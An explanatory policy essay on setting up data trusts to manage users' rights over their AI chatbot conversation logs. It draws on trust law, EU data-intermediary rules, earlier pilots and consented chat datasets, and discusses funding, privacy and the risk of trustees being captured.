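People who confide in a companion app have no institution, such as a school district, to negotiate for them. A data trust would give them an independent trustee, who would exercise many users' data rights for their benefit. Nobody seems to have set one up for AI conversations yet, so the evidence comes from trust law, experiments with other kinds of data, and collections of chats that people have agreed to share.

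### What a trustee would hold

In medieval England, a landowner leaving on crusade might transfer his land to a friend who promised to look after it for his family. The ordinary courts treated the friend as the owner, so the family had no remedy if he kept the land for himself. A separate court began to enforce such promises, and trust law developed from its rulings. In a trust, the settlor transfers something to a trustee, who manages it for the beneficiaries.

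Delacroix and Lawrence, in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), propose that people pool their data rights in a trust. Each user would be both a settlor and a beneficiary. The trustees would negotiate with companies for the members and owe them undivided loyalty. They could take a salary, but they couldn't profit from the data or let their own interests conflict with the members'. If a member took them to court, the trustees would have to show that they had acted properly.

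A legal report for the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British nonprofit, argued that nobody can hold data in trust because data aren't property. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust holds rights. Trustees often hold bank accounts, for example, and a bank account is only a right to demand payment from the bank. A trustee could similarly hold a user's right to demand a copy of a chat from OpenAI, whoever owns the chat.

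This answers the point about property, but the user must also be able to transfer the right. The GDPR lets a nonprofit complain to a regulator or go to court on someone's behalf. It doesn't provide for transferring the rights to see, erase or move data, so Delacroix and Lawrence think legislators would have to act.

Until then, users can appoint an agent. California's privacy law expressly allows this, and the nonprofit Consumer Reports has an app, Permission Slip, that sends companies deletion requests for its users. Unlike a trustee, who would make the decisions, an agent follows the user's instructions. An agent's authority also normally ends when the user dies, which may be when the log matters most.

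Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts with different terms. One might share data freely with medical researchers, another might try to earn as much as possible, and a third might share almost nothing. People would pick one and switch if they changed their minds. Leaving could be difficult when several people's data are mixed, as with a family's smart speaker. A chat account usually has one user, so leaving would be easier, but a departing member couldn't take back chats that a company had already trained on.

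### Cooperatives, intermediaries and loyal developers

Other arrangements also put someone between users and the companies that want their data, or change what those companies owe.

| Arrangement | Who decides how the data are used | What they owe the user |
|---|---|---|
| Data trust | The trustee, under terms the user chose | Undivided loyalty, enforceable in court |
| Cooperative | The members, by vote or each for their own data | Whatever its rules and cooperative law require |
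| EU data intermediary | Usually the user, with the intermediary making the connection | Neutrality, and care for the user's best interest when helping them use their rights |
| Donation | The user once, then the recipient | What the consent form and data-protection law require |
| Developer with a duty of loyalty | The developer | Loyalty, alongside its duties to shareholders |

The last arrangement comes from the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who argues that online companies should owe their users duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) applies the same standard to chatbots. Delacroix and Lawrence object that a company can't be wholly loyal to users while making money from their data for shareholders. The objection is strong when a chatbot's developer sells advertising. Still, a legal duty on developers would protect everyone who uses a chatbot,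 including the many people who would never join a trust.

The European Union has tried to create a market for neutral data intermediaries. Its Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, requires them to notify a national authority and to keep the service in a separate legal entity. They may charge for connecting people with organisations that want data, but they can't sell the data or use it to build their own products, according to the European Commission's public register.

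Few companies have registered as data intermediaries. The European Commission had expected 100 to 150 but counted 27 in late 2025, and the register listed 33 in May 2026. Some governments were slow to name the authorities that register providers. Providers also complained that the limits on enriching and analysing data made it hard to run a profitable business. An intermediary needs to be neutral to be trusted, but neutrality rules out the most obvious ways to fund it.

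The Commission has proposed loosening the rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, registration would become voluntary, and only registered companies could use the EU's official label. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that the label could then mean very little.

The proposal isn't law yet. Member states agreed on their negotiating position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and a Council text describes the present rules as "overly stringent". MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that the European Parliament's draft contained new rules on intermediaries. But Parliament has paused its talks because its largest group is split, according to *Digital Omnibus* (December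 2026) by Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business lobby.

### Pilots in Britain and a plan for Toronto

The British government paid the Open Data Institute (ODI) to test data trusts in three pilots that ended in March 2019. The pilots covered the illegal wildlife trade, food waste, and parking and energy in the London borough of Greenwich. The ODI reported huge demand from organisations and concluded that existing legal structures could support a data trust. But the pilots only examined whether trusts would be useful. When they ended, the wildlife partners were still looking for money to set one up.

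Most of the data in these pilots came from organisations, such as companies that run charging points for electric cars. The Data Trusts Initiative (2021) describes a different kind of trust, in which individuals pool their own legal rights. The pilots therefore provide little evidence about whether ordinary people would join a trust, or whether a developer would listen to one.

The best-known failure was in Toronto, where Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, won a competition in 2017 to redevelop part of the waterfront as a "smart city" full of cameras and sensors. The company designed its own proposed regulator, an "Urban Data Trust" that would approve the collection and use of the data. National Magazine's *Designing data trusts* explains that this wasn't a trust in law, because it had no clear beneficiaries or purpose. Signs would have told passers-by about the sensors, and anyone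 who objected would have had to leave the area.

Sidewalk Labs gave up the idea of a data trust in October 2019 and accepted that Waterfront Toronto, the public agency in charge of the site, would lead on privacy. It abandoned the whole project in May 2020. *Sidewalk Labs’ Toronto project was dead on arrival* (Hackett, 2020) quotes the company's official reason, the "unprecedented economic uncertainty" of the pandemic, while National Magazine blames distrust of its plans for personal data. Distrust probably contributed more to the end of the trust than to the end of the project, which continued for about six months after the trust was dropped. A log trust designed by OpenAI or Anthropic would face the same distrust.

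### A health cooperative and fifteen choirs' worth of caution

MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, gives people encrypted accounts for their health data. Account holders decide study by study whether to share, and those who join the cooperative can vote on how it runs. Thousands of people used it to record their symptoms for a pollen allergy study. MIDATA shows that people will share sensitive data through a cooperative they can join, but they chose the studies themselves rather than delegating the decision.

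An art project has come closer to a trust for AI training. Fifteen British choirs recorded songs for a dataset, and an intermediary turned their preferences into rules for its use. Serpentine, a London arts organisation, provided the legal entity that could sign and enforce agreements. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (2024) describes the intermediary's work as important, but leaves open how to do it for datasets with many contributors. Chat logs would raise this problem, because a million strangers can't meet to discuss their chats about health the way a choir can meet to discuss a recording it made for a dataset.

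### Chats that people agreed to share

Researchers have collected millions of chats with users' agreement and without a trustee. Two large collections are public. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) uses a third, made up of the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of Americans whom the data company Measure Protocol recruited and paid.

| Collection | Size | How users agreed | Who can read it |
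|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | About 1 million conversations from 205,000 internet addresses | They accepted a notice in return for free use of OpenAI's models | Anyone, though researchers must apply for the toxic chats |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations from 210,000 addresses | They accepted the terms of a free site for trying out models | Anyone who accepts its licence |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 people | They opted in and received payment | Authorised members of the research team |

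The two public collections mostly show brief visits, with about five conversations per address. People who try models on a research site are also more likely to be programmers, hobbyists or people testing the models' limits. More than a tenth of users' messages in WildChat were toxic. The paid donors contributed over 400 prompts each on average, from their own accounts, so their histories reveal more about everyday use. But people who will sell their chats may differ from other users, and those who care most about privacy are probably missing.

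Removing names from chat logs has only partly worked. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) found identifying details in 48% of the translation requests it examined in WildChat, perhaps because people paste in whole letters and emails. It also found that software that looks for such details misses sensitive subjects, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

Someone who regrets sharing a chat can do little once strangers have downloaded it. The licence for LMSYS-Chat-1M bans data users from identifying anyone and lets the organisers demand that they delete their copies, but the organisers can't check that everyone complies. Wang and colleagues kept the raw chats in restricted systems, which makes promises about the data easier to enforce. The donors still depended on the data company and the researchers to look after their interests.

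An intermediary can also abuse its position. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that Urban VPN, a free browser extension with millions of users, had been copying users' conversations with chatbots and passing them to a data broker. The extension's privacy policy mentioned the collection. A trustee who did this for profit would break the duty of loyalty regardless of what its privacy policy said.

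### How a log trust could work

Suppose the man who told a chatbot about his headaches wants to help medical research but doesn't want his chats used for advertising. He could join a trust with those terms:

1. He signs a deed that gives the trustee his rights over his chats, as far as the law allows, and makes the trustee his agent for the rest.
2. The trustee tells the developer, which attaches a record of his permissions to his account. The developer keeps the chats, and the trust keeps only the permissions.
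3. The developer's software checks the record before any secondary use. It goes ahead if the terms already allow the use, and otherwise asks the trustee.
4. The trust logs each request and decision, and he can see those that affect him.
5. If he leaves or switches, the developer applies his new choice to later uses. Existing licences end on a date fixed in advance.

One decision by the trustee would cover every member, so a developer wouldn't need separate permission from each one. But the trustee would need different rules for different kinds of requests.

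Safety classifiers have to scan chats without waiting for the trust's board to approve each scan, so the trust deed would permit automated scanning in advance and let the developer's reviewers open flagged chats. In return, the developer would tell the trust about every review, which would help the trust protect its members. For example, if the trust noticed that reviewers kept opening the chats of people with chronic pain, it could ask the developer to fix the classifier. It could also help a member appeal against a wrongful ban.

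Some members of a data trust will be guilty of crimes. A trustee's duty of loyalty doesn't require helping a member hurt someone, but the trust deed should state this plainly and let the developer call the police about an imminent threat without asking the trust first.

In an urgent investigation, the trust could separate saving a log from reading it. If an official investigator reported a death, a duty officer could order the developer to preserve the log within an hour, at any time of day. A trustee on call would then decide who could read which part, and the full board would review the decision within a week.

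This would work well for a family trying to learn why a relative had died, especially if the relative had left instructions. It would work badly for Suzanne Adams's estate, which wants the chats of the son who killed her, because his trustee would owe loyalty to him. A trust's deed could let an official investigator read a member's log after the member had killed or seriously injured someone, but people who dislike that clause could choose another trust. Victims would therefore need a legal right to see the logs that doesn't depend on what the user signed.

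The trustee could license chats for training a safety classifier but refuse to license them for training the chatbot, a choice that users of Claude don't have now. A licence would specify the purpose, the number of chats, the price, an end date and the details that the developer must remove before training, including facts about users' relatives.

The trustee would also need to know whether the developer had kept to the licence. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for other kinds of training data, includes a verification system for this reason. A log trust could add invented chats with unusual phrases to the logs and test whether later models recognised them. A negative result wouldn't prove much, because models often don't memorise something they have seen only once, so the trust would also need a right to inspect the developer's training records.

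A doctor might apply to a data trust to find out how often chatbots tell people with dangerous headaches to seek urgent care. The trust would first check whether the answer could be found in existing statistics. If not, it could run the doctor's program where the chats are stored and release only the totals, after someone had checked them for private details. OpenSAFELY already runs researchers' programs on English patients' medical records in this way, and the researchers never receive the records themselves.

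Because a study of a developer's failures might embarrass the developer, the trust would do better to have willing members' chats copied to an independent secure facility than to let the developer run the study. The facility would delete the chats when the study ended.

### Paying for it

Suppose a trust employs 20 people at $100,000 each and spends another $1 million a year on security, insurance and audits. Its $3 million annual budget would come to $100 per member with 30,000 members and $1 per member with 3 million, though a trust of the larger size would need more staff. The cost per member would therefore be highest when the trust was new and had the least to offer.

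Membership fees would keep the trustee independent but exclude people who couldn't pay. Licence fees would avoid that exclusion, but a trustee who relied on them to pay staff would have a reason to approve developers' requests. Delacroix and Lawrence ask whether the public should fund trustees as it funds doctors in many countries. A levy on large developers, set by law and shared among trustees according to membership, seems the most promising source, because no developer could cut off a trustee who refused it a licence. Trustees' pay shouldn't rise with the number of licences they grant.

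### Why developers might refuse

Developers already have the logs and, by default, may train on most consumers' chats. A trust could tell its members to opt out together, but if 1% of users belonged to it, the loss would barely affect a developer. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposes gaining leverage by controlling access to scarce training data, which is hard to do with chats the developer collects itself. A small trust could have more influence if its members' chats were hard to replace, as those of nurses or people recovering from a crisis might be.

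A general trust would probably need a law requiring developers to follow its instructions. The EU's Digital Markets Act is a partial model. It requires the largest platforms to give users, or third parties those users authorise, continuous access to their data from the services the Act covers. Under the GDPR, a trust may have to wait up to a month for a response to each request. Extending the Act's duty to every major chatbot would remove that wait.

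The Digital Omnibus could instead make it harder for trusts to obtain users' logs. The Commission's proposal would let companies refuse access requests that abuse the GDPR for purposes other than data protection. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work, and *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports that a study from the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the package would weaken employees' data rights. A company might also treat a trust's requests for research or bargaining as abuse. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026) reports that member states want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which would at least stop developers from arguing that fewer chats count as personal data.

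### Thieves and subpoenas

A trust that stored every member's chats would be an obvious target for hackers. A breach like PowerSchool's would do far more damage if it exposed what people had confided to chatbots. Lawyers could also send one subpoena to the trust instead of several to different developers.

A trust that doesn't store the logs itself avoids most of this, and Delacroix and Lawrence expect that some trusts would leave members' data where it is already held. But a thief who broke into such a trust could still use its authority to order copies of everyone's chats. The trust should therefore have no power to export chats in bulk to itself. Any large release should require approval from two trustees and a delay long enough for someone to notice an improper request.

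A judge could also order a trustee who can fetch logs to hand them over, because discovery covers documents that a party controls. A trustee who can only approve or refuse other people's uses would be in a stronger position to resist such an order, but the developer would still have the logs and could be ordered to produce them. Members who want more protection could hold their own encryption keys, as some business customers do, but few would look after them well, and anyone who lost their key would lose their chats.

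### Getting people to join

Delacroix and Lawrence worry that the people who join data trusts will be those who already understand the risks. They suggest that large companies should have to tell users about trusts, and that the state might enrol everyone else in a default trust, as some countries enrol workers in a pension. They accept that default enrolment is paternalistic and would need regular reminders and an easy way to leave.

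Enrolling people by default would be easier to justify if the default trustee could only refuse uses of their chats. It could block advertising based on the chats, for example, but would need people's active agreement before licensing anything. This would protect people who never read the terms, but it would leave researchers and safety teams with only the chats of those who chose to share, who may include few people in crisis.

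### Trustees who stop serving their members

A developer could win over a trustee without paying a bribe. Trustees would meet its staff every month and might hope to work there one day, while most members would never attend a meeting. Elections, published decisions and a ban of some years on taking jobs with developers would reduce this risk. A court could remove a disloyal trustee, which is an advantage over a cooperative or a company's advisory board. But somebody would have to notice the disloyalty and pay for a lawyer.

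Switching trusts is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A customer can tell when a bank charges too much, but the man with the headaches couldn't easily tell whether his trustee had agreed to a poor licence, because the harm might appear years later or affect someone else.

His wife has no say in this. Delacroix and Lawrence want trustees to check that members are entitled to hand over the data they bring. They don't claim to have solved the problem of data about several people, but for genetic data they suggest a family trust that also benefits relatives who contributed no data. A log trust could similarly promise to consider the people its members write about, and require developers to remove those people's details before training. But his wife could hardly enforce that promise without knowing about the chat.
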